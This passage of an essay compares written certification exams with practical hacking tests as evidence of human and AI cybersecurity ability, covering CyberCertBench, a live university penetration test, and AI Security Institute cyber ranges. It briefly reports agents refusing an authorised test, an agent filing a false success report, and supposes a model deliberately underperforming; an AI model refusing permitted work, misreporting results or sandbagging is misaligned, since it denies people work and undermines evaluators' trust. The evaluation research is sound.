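The models do well on general security knowledge, which many websites and textbooks cover, and badly on details specific to one supplier's products. An employer who runs Fortinet firewalls would learn little from a model's high score on general questions. However, the models had to answer from memory, while an engineer setting up a firewall can consult the manual. An agent, a model that uses tools in a loop to act as well as answer, could do the same.

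Keppler and colleagues did not test any people on their questions. Their 80% "human expert baseline" is only a typical pass mark, and they do not report how certificate holders would score on this set. They collected the questions from brain dumps on websites such as ExamTopics, and warn that people tend to share difficult or surprising ones. They checked the answers by hand and dropped questions that used pictures or asked candidates to drag items into place, so the benchmark is further from practical work than the real exams. They also gave no credit for partly correct answers, and showed the models five worked examples before each question, which no human candidate gets.

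The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so more recent ones may do better, though newer models do not always score higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, had a higher average than the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Ten professionals and seven agents on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and seven AI agents look for weaknesses in a large research university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Six of the agents already existed, and the researchers built the seventh, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor model hands out work to other agents, and a separate module checks each finding before submission. The researchers tested two versions, one that used GPT-5 throughout and one that used several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and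 Google as supervisors, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing the delegated work.

Each person had up to ten hours of active work over four days. ARTEMIS had 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. The people and agents started from the same type of virtual machine, with the same student-level account. University IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

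#### How the scoring worked

Each valid finding earned points for severity and for difficulty. Severity (W) was worth 8 points for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for information only. Difficulty had two parts, each on a scale of 1 to 10: how hard the weakness was to detect (D) and how hard it was to exploit (E). A tester who exploited the weakness scored

D + E + W

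while one who only confirmed that it existed scored

D − 0.2E + W

A critical weakness with a detection difficulty of 2 and an exploit difficulty of 5 earned 15 points if exploited and 9 if only confirmed. This scoring rule rewards technical skill more than an ordinary client would, since a client mostly wants to know about the most dangerous problems.

| Place | Tester | Valid reports | Score | Certificates listed |
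|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | 8, including OSCP |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | |
| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 of 8 | 90.0 | 5 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 of 13 | 85.8 | 7 |
| 5 | Professional 5 | 7 of 7 | 68.4 | 3, including OSCP |
| 6 | Professional 3 | 7 of 7 | 65.0 | 1, the OSCP |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | |
| 8 | Professional 8 | 4 of 4 | 53.0 | 1 |
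| 9 | Professional 9 | 5 of 6 | 48.0 | 2 |
| 10 | Professional 10 | 6 of 6 | 39.0 | 1 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | |
| 12 | Professional 6 | 3 of 4 | 26.4 | 1, the OSCP |
| 13 | Professional 7 | 3 of 3 | 25.4 | 2, including OSCP |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 | |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The researchers designed both the agent and the scoring, which is a reason for caution. But if the scoring had counted only severity and not difficulty, ARTEMIS would still have placed second, behind Professional 4 instead of Professional 1.

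Three agents are missing from the table because they found nothing. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early. ARTEMIS did not refuse, although it used the same models as the two that did. GPT-5 got 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, so a practical score measures a model together with the software around it.

#### False reports

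The professionals submitted 71 reports, of which 69 were valid. The agents in the table submitted 41, of which 27 were valid. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page, which someone using a browser would have seen immediately.

Invalid reports earned no points and carried no penalty. ARTEMIS finished 5.2 points ahead of Professional 2 with two invalid reports, so a penalty of more than 2.6 points for each would have put it in third place. Such a penalty seems reasonable, because the client's staff have to investigate every report.

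#### What the people were paid and what the agents cost

Each professional committed to at least ten hours of work for a flat $2,000. They earned nothing extra for finding more, whereas bug bounty programmes pay for each weakness reported. Some may have put in less effort than they would have for a paying client or a bounty. Personnel psychologists distinguish maximum performance from typical performance, and the study therefore measures something between the two.

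Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS's cost of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional penetration tester. The $18 is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 and $59 include only the fees for using the models, not the wages of the researcher who watched every agent session or the IT employee who monitored the network.

#### What people and agents found

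The ten human testers found 49 different valid weaknesses in total, and most weaknesses were found by only one or two testers. Eight of the ten found a critical flaw in a Windows machine that ARTEMIS missed because it could not properly use a graphical interface. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that no human tester got into, because their browsers would not open its outdated web page.

The researchers also gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed. They tried five levels of hint for each weakness, with a two-hour limit, and the agent succeeded in 8 of the 20 trials. It found each weakness at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was noticing weaknesses rather than exploiting them. A practical exam that tells candidates which machines are vulnerable would leave much of that difficulty untested.

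Two advantages may have influenced the ranking. Professional 1 researched the network extensively from outside before receiving the virtual machine. The paper also reports that the researchers designed a second version of their agent's software after studying how Professional 2 had worked on this network. If that version came second, it had the benefit of that earlier attempt. With only ten people, the researchers could not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

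### Whether certificates tracked the ranking

Unusually, the study lists every professional's certificates beside a measure of their work. Five of the ten held the OSCP, and they ranked 1st, 4th, 5th, 9th and 10th among the people. Their average score was 59, compared with 63 for the other five. In this small group, holding an OSCP did not predict who did better.

All five professionals in the study without the OSCP held another certificate that requires a practical exam, such as the Certified Red Team Operator, and none of the ten listed the CISSP. The study therefore can't show whether written or practical certificates better identify good penetration testers, or whether certified testers beat uncertified ones. The researchers also picked experienced people, eight of whom had found publicly recorded software flaws or similar weaknesses for clients. The narrow range of skill in such a group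 lowers correlations, an effect called range restriction.

The number of certificates tracked the ranking much better than holding the OSCP did. The top three people held eight, five and seven certificates, and nobody else held more than three. The rank correlation between the number of certificates and the score is about 0.73. Each exam may add some evidence about a person's skill, or people who are already skilled and keen may collect more certificates. The pattern was found by looking through the data afterwards, in a sample of ten, so it needs testing on new people.

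Lin and colleagues describe certificates as reliable indicators of competence, citing pay and employers' preferences. Their own ranking is more direct evidence of competence, because it is based on what the testers found.

### Hack The Box's benchmark

Other tests give agents practical tasks without comparing them with people. Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026) tested ten models on ten web security challenges, with ten attempts per model at each challenge. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent found the hidden string within 100 turns. The agents could check immediately whether a string was right, which OSCP candidates cannot do.

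Most models solved nearly all the very easy and easy challenges and did much worse on the medium ones. At the hard level, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved two challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one on a single attempt, and the other eight models solved none. With only ten challenges across four levels, the results are weak evidence about hard web challenges in general. Some slow attempts also failed because they reached the 100-turn limit.

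Hack The Box concludes that human experts "still vastly outperform AI" in creative attacks and long-term planning, but its article gives no human results on these challenges. The company sells hacking labs and certificates to people and offers its benchmark to companies that want to test their own models, so it benefits if people believe that human skill remains essential and that AI models need testing. Its solve counts are more useful than its conclusion, although they describe the models of early 2026 and soon went out of date.

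### RAND's two studies

RAND, an American research organisation, first studied whether AI helps people with hacking tasks, and then whether an AI agent could do the same tasks alone. Participants in the first trial included novices and people with technical backgrounds, some in security. They had up to eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. AI assistance gave them no statistically significant gain, and they almost never solved the harder challenges.

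In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for all of them totaled less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

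The later study used newer models, which acted on their own instead of advising a person. Either change could account for much of the improvement. The earlier result is also weaker than it sounds, because a trial can't detect much benefit on challenges that hardly anybody solves with or without help.

In one case, a model found and used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. RAND treats this as a finding about real attacks, where an intruder might exploit what an earlier one left behind. But it is a flaw in a test of a model's ability, like giving an OSCP candidate a machine that somebody else has partly broken into.

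The title's claim about novices is an inference, because the researchers ran the agent themselves and did not repeat the trial with new volunteers. The inference is plausible for these challenges, since the instructions needed no expertise, but on a real network, someone might have to judge which findings are false, as the university study suggests.

The two disqualified CyberMetric volunteers showed that novices could match veterans on a written test by copying a chatbot's answers. In RAND's earlier trial, which used hacking tasks and a stronger chatbot, people still had to carry out the advice, notice when it failed and ask a better question. An agent that does those steps itself removes much of the need for a skilled person. RAND tested only practical tasks, so neither study shows whether the models' knowledge had improved as much as their ability to act.

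### The AI Security Institute's 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. One range takes 32 steps to complete, starting with the first break-in. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A newer version did so in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

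Long attacks require high reliability at each step. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each one to finish 32 steps three times in ten. To finish six times in ten, it would need 98.4%, which means cutting its failure rate per step by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%. In practice, some steps are much harder than others and an agent can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative.

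Each version had ten attempts, so the improvement could also be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of at least three successes in either direction would appear about a quarter of the time. All 20 attempts were on the same simulated network, so they can't show whether a model's success varies from task to task as much as soldiers' and medical students' did.

Sperisen and colleagues expect ranges of this kind to become too easy soon because the simulated networks have no defenders, and they recommend adding some who can detect and respond to attacks. The university network's defenders had agreed not to block the testers. Neither test therefore shows how an agent would do against a security team trying to stop it, and the OSCP does not test people on this either. The institute's result covers only practical work, and Keppler and colleagues do not discuss Mythos Preview.

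### Models with scores on both kinds of test

For a few models, scores on certification questions and hacking tasks can be put side by side using results from different studies. Some of the hacking scores come from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks.

| Model | Certification questions | Hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 61% of 238 Cisco questions | 6 of 7 tasks, with a person running the commands |
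| GPT-5 | Among the highest scores in CyberCertBench | 46% of Cybench tasks; 7th, 11th and 15th of 15 on the university network |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lower average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in CyberCertBench | 55% of Cybench tasks; one of two models to solve a hard Hack The Box challenge |

GPT-5 seems stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on certification questions and weaker on hacking tasks. This suggests that written scores can rank models wrongly for practical work, as they sometimes do with people. However, the Cybench scores in the table come from different testers, and Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5 only one attempt at each task. Its score rose from 46% to 49% when they ran it in ARTEMIS instead of CyAgent, but they attributed the difference, about one task, to chance.

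Even a fair comparison of these two models would include too few candidates to estimate the link between written and practical scores. To estimate it, researchers could adapt the American military's design by writing questions about the faults in a set of target machines, then giving both the questions and the machines to a few dozen models. They would need to use the same agent software for every model, because on the university network the software alone changed GPT-5's score nearly threefold.

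## Which conclusions from exam scores carry over from people to AI

An employer who sees "CISSP" on a job application usually concludes more than the exam measured, assuming that the applicant has handled some of the systems in the questions and could deal with a problem that no question covered. This is reasonable because people tend to learn facts and skills together, ISC2 requires years of work as well as a pass, nobody can memorise enough answers to pass without understanding the material, and the candidate has not seen the questions beforehand. None of these can be taken for granted with an AI model.

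### What a written pass assumes about the candidate

A person who can explain how an intruder moves from one Windows account to another has probably tried it in a lab or watched a colleague deal with it. Even in people, though, knowing and doing are only loosely connected. American tank crews' written and hands-on scores, for example, correlated at only 0.47. The connection may be even looser in a model, because developers first train it to predict text, including many public explanations of security work. It gets practice with tools mostly from later training, and developers choose how much to give.

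Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a short exam works for people. People misunderstand a concept in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to expose the mistake. The same questions can test a model's understanding only if it goes wrong in the ways people do.

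To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example wrong, compared with the half they would have got wrong by guessing.

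The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the concepts came from security, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models in security. The researchers also assume that a person who can define a concept can use it. The military results give reason to doubt this for practical skills, so people and models probably differ less than the paper suggests. Its main point still holds, because an exam that catches the usual human mistakes may miss a model's.

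The CISSP's experience requirement has no real equivalent for AI models. A CISSP holder has five years of paid work endorsed by somebody in the industry, while a model that answers the same questions has met only the exam requirement. The best substitute would be a record of the model's earlier work, including its failures, which a developer or a large customer might have. The lack of an equivalent matters less for the OSCP, because people can take that exam without any experience.

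A written exam is informative partly because people can't memorize everything it might ask. The CISSP covers so much that candidates have to learn principles and work out many of the answers, as they will at work. A model has read far more than any candidate and can recall a lot of it, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that it worked anything out. ChatGPT did better on Cisco questions that tested recall than on those that required reasoning, and it did best on the exam that people find hardest.

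That last result would be a problem for an adaptive exam. ISC2's software estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions a candidate gets right, using difficulty ratings based on human candidates. A model that gets "hard" questions right and some "easy" ones wrong would get a misleading estimate. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) still recommends adaptive testing for AI, but with each question's difficulty estimated from other models' answers. It cites research that reproduced models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with thousands of questions, using only 100 of them. Adaptive testing can therefore work for AI even where human difficulty ratings don't apply.

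Finally, examiners try to keep their questions secret. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* points out that a person who saw the paper the night before faces disqualification whatever her score, because the score no longer supports any conclusion about her. Models may also have seen the questions beforehand, because researchers took most of their certification questions from public websites. An evaluator can fix this by writing new questions, but that doesn't address the other three differences.

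### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against professional exams

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it publicised the model's results on professional exams, including a reported score in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that month in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil.

Narayanan and Kapoor began with contamination. Another researcher, Horace He, had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and none of ten recent ones. If the date made no difference, the chance of this split would be about 1 in 185,000. Narayanan and Kapoor then found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 and none published after 12 September, which matches the month its training data ended.

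They could not repeat this test on the professional exams, whose questions do not divide neatly by date. They criticised OpenAI's check, which looked in the training data for three 50-character pieces of each question and could miss a copy with different names and numbers. However, OpenAI appears to have used a newly made bar exam, so contamination explains the famous bar exam score less well than it explains the others.

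The rest of their argument doesn't depend on contamination. Any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work, so a model that has read thousands of old questions can answer new ones with shallower reasoning than a student needs. Exams also give a lot of weight to subject knowledge, because it is easier to test than practical skill, and subject knowledge is what language models are best at. Eric Martínez, who re-examined the bar result, found some support for this. He said in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that, compared with practising lawyers, GPT-4 did worst on the essays, which are closer to lawyers' daily work.

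Narayanan and Kapoor also thought it far-fetched that ChatGPT could replace professionals. That judgement has held up less well than their argument about exams. In security, an agent has since outscored nine of ten professionals on a live university network. The researchers learned this by having the agent do the work rather than sit an exam, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended.

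### The reply that scores rise together

The strongest reply is that an exam doesn't have to resemble the work if its scores correlate with performance at the work. Employers already use job knowledge tests on that basis.

There is good evidence that something similar holds for AI models, and that a model that does well on written questions will usually do well on practical tasks too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that pairs of benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.73. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores across many benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science, had the most weight in that factor, ahead of the more practical SWE-bench Verified.

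*APTBench* (2025), by contrast, found weak correlations, most of them negative, between models' scores on agent tasks and their scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. In an invented example that shows how both results could be right, five current models take a written exam and try 40 hacking tasks.

| Model | Written exam (100 questions) | Hacking tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
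| A | 98 | 12 |
| B | 97 | 30 |
| C | 96 | 9 |
| D | 95 | 26 |
| E | 94 | 17 |

All five models pass the exam easily, and the correlation between exam score and tasks solved is about −0.11. The four-question gap between A and E could easily come from the choice of questions, but the 21-task gap between B and C is far too big to come from the choice of tasks. Someone using the exam to decide which model needs the strictest safeguards would start with A, although B solved two and a half times as many tasks.

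Adding an older model that got 61 questions right and solved two tasks raises the correlation to 0.64, although the first five models' results haven't changed. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own figures, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Among models of similar age and strength, the narrow range of scores hides whatever link there is, an effect called range restriction.

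The ceiling in this example is realistic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models consistently score above 85% to 90% on benchmarks of static knowledge and professional exams. Harder questions would spread the scores out again. But if they are hard because they concern obscure details of one product, as Fortinet's questions were, the exam will rank models by which of those details they happen to remember.

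Epoch AI also asks why one factor explains so much of the variation in models' scores. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that any improvement helps with everything. Or developers may be working on many separate abilities because customers want them all. In the second case, a developer could raise a model's exam scores and neglect its hacking, or do the reverse. A smaller, borderline significant factor gives this some support. It separates models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, mostly Anthropic's Claude models, from a group that includes GPT-5. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ in the same direction on certification questions and hacking tasks.

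Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of the link so far in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*. They recorded 15 models doing simulated customer-service tasks for a bank and scored the sessions on seven operations, such as choosing the next action and recovering from an error. They then predicted each model's scores from its results on ordinary benchmarks, using a method fitted only to models from other families. The predictions beat a simple average for all seven operations, but they missed a good deal.

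For example, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had close scores on a large multiple-choice knowledge test (91.6 and 91.0), but scored 69.4 and 40.7 for recovering from errors in the banking tasks. An employer who compared them only on the knowledge test would have missed this gap. Banking is different from hacking, but recovering from a failed step is important in both.

An evaluator can use a written exam score to tell roughly which generation a model belongs to, but the score is much less useful for choosing between models of the same generation. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) suggests a better way to make predictions. It rates how much each task demands of several general abilities and places models on the same scales, a method that predicted success on unseen tasks well. Security evaluators could try this with target machines, rating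 each one for the knowledge and planning needed to break in.

### Deciding what the score should prove

Much of this dispute comes from people drawing different conclusions from the same score. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that validity belongs to a conclusion, not to a test. They show how the same GPQA score can support a modest claim but not an ambitious one. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

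Suppose a model gets 95% on a set of CISSP-style questions. Three people might draw these conclusions:

- **It can answer other CISSP-style questions.** This needs evidence that the set covers all eight domains and that the model had not seen it before.
- **It can break into computers.** This needs evidence that scores on such questions predict success at hacking tasks across many models, and no study seems to have collected it.
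- **It understands security as an expert does.** This needs an agreed account of what expert understanding consists of, along with tests of each part, and is out of reach for now.

In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) separate a broad idea, such as "hacking ability", from an explicit definition of it, the test that applies the definition, and the resulting scores. They argue that AI researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the test without defining it. Anyone defining hacking ability has to decide whether it includes avoiding detection, or finding many small weaknesses instead of one serious one. On the university network, the ranking of the top testers depended on whether they earned points for difficulty as well as severity.

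ISC2 does have an explicit definition, from its job task analysis, but it defines a job that people do, with human strengths and limits in mind. Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving models competency tests designed for humans. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) gives the reason that the link between an ability and the questions that reveal it may hold in people but not in AI systems.

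### Minimum competence and maximum danger

Certification bodies mainly worry about overestimating ability, while people who assess the danger of AI models mainly worry about underestimating it. A certification body does harm when it passes an incompetent person, because clients will rely on her. It can tolerate failing some competent people, who can try again. So it sets a pass mark at a minimum standard and limits the help a candidate can use. Someone assessing a model does harm by clearing one that can carry out serious attacks, so she needs to know what the model can do at its best, with good tools and many attempts.

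A certificate means less if the candidate passed on the tenth attempt. For a model, one success in ten attempts is enough to show that it can do the attack, because an attacker can run it ten times.

Failures are correspondingly weak evidence of safety. If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 failures without a success. A 1% rate matters because somebody who ran the model 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers can't always retry so freely, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

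The distinction is between two uses of a test, and it does not exactly match the one between people and AI. Like an employer, a company that wants a model to do its penetration testing cares about how the model usually performs and how many false reports it files. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. For a danger assessor, those successes clearly show that the model can carry out the attack, but for a company that needs the work done reliably, the same result is a 70% failure rate. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly say that the same evidence can justify going ahead in one setting and stopping in another. They advise people to decide how much risk they will accept before they look at the result.

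### What each result establishes

**A written pass** by a person shows that she knows the material well enough to meet the standard. If the certification also requires work experience, as the CISSP does, a pass is also modest evidence that she can do related work. Among the tank crews, scoring in the top half on the written test raised the chance of scoring in the top half on the hands-on test from 50% to 66%. A written pass by a model shows that it can answer questions of that kind, which is useful to know if its job is to explain a standard to staff. It is weak evidence that the model can hack, because nearly every recent model would pass. If half of all models could complete a certain attack, and 98% of those and 90% of the rest passed the exam, a pass would raise the chance that a model could complete the attack from 50% to 52%.

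Failing a written exam may matter much less for a model than for a person. A person who fails usually has gaps in her knowledge, though if she was close to the pass mark she may have been unlucky. She can look some of it up at work, but slowly, and only if she knows there is something to look up. An agent with access to the manual can find a command or a product setting in seconds, and ChatGPT solved most of its hacking tasks with a person's help despite its poor marks on Cisco questions. So a danger assessor should not clear a model because it failed a written exam. A fail is more serious if the model lacks a concept than if it lacks details, because it won't know what to search for, but the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

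**A practical pass** is the strongest of the four results for both people and AI. It shows that the candidate could do tasks of that kind under those conditions, provided that nobody supplied the solution. Examiners therefore have to rule out bought walkthroughs and stand-ins, while AI evaluators have to rule out contamination, flaws in the test environment and progress that another model left behind on the target. An employer can assume that a person who broke into six machines can also read a client's email and notice when a server has a login page. These assumptions are less safe for a model, as ARTEMIS's trouble with a graphical interface shows. The narrow conclusion may still be enough for someone assessing danger, because a model that can carry out one harmful attack is a concern even if it can do nothing else.

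A failed practical exam is the result people most often misread. A person may fail because she lacks the skill, or because of nerves or an unlucky set of machines. A model may also fail because the software around it is poor, because it runs out of turns or because it refuses the task. It could even underperform deliberately if its training had rewarded that.

An evaluator can check most of these explanations. She can read the record of what the model did, try other software, allow more attempts, give hints as Lin and colleagues did, and use a version of the model that the developer has trained not to refuse. If the model still fails, that is fairly good evidence that it can't do the task yet. The test needs repeating when better software appears, because new software can improve an agent overnight without any change to its model, whereas a person's skill changes slowly.

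### Exam machines are artificial too

An obvious objection is that practical exams have the same fault critics find in written ones, which is that they don't test real hacking. Examiners build the target machines to be breakable, and nobody defends them. A candidate knows from the start that there is a way in, which a real attacker would have to find out, and she doesn't need to avoid detection.

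Passing a practical test on an undefended network is weak evidence that a candidate could attack a company whose staff are watching for intruders. But the test does require the candidate to look for a weakness, run the attack, see that it has failed and try something else. A written test includes neither these steps nor the defenders, so drawing any conclusion about attacks from it takes a longer chain of reasoning.

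Artificial conditions can also make a test harder than a real attack. An OSCP candidate has to break into the machines that OffSec gives her, while a criminal can try thousands of companies and pick one that hasn't installed an update. Time limits and banned tools also hold the candidate back. Someone assessing the danger of an AI therefore can't assume that a practical test overstates the threat.

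Evaluators can make tests less artificial by using a live network, as Lin and colleagues did, or by adding defenders to a simulated one, as Sperisen and colleagues recommend. They could also include some machines with no planted weakness and give credit for correctly reporting that no way in was found. This would take little extra work. Candidates, human or AI, could no longer assume that every machine is breakable, and they would be penalised for reporting weaknesses that are not there.
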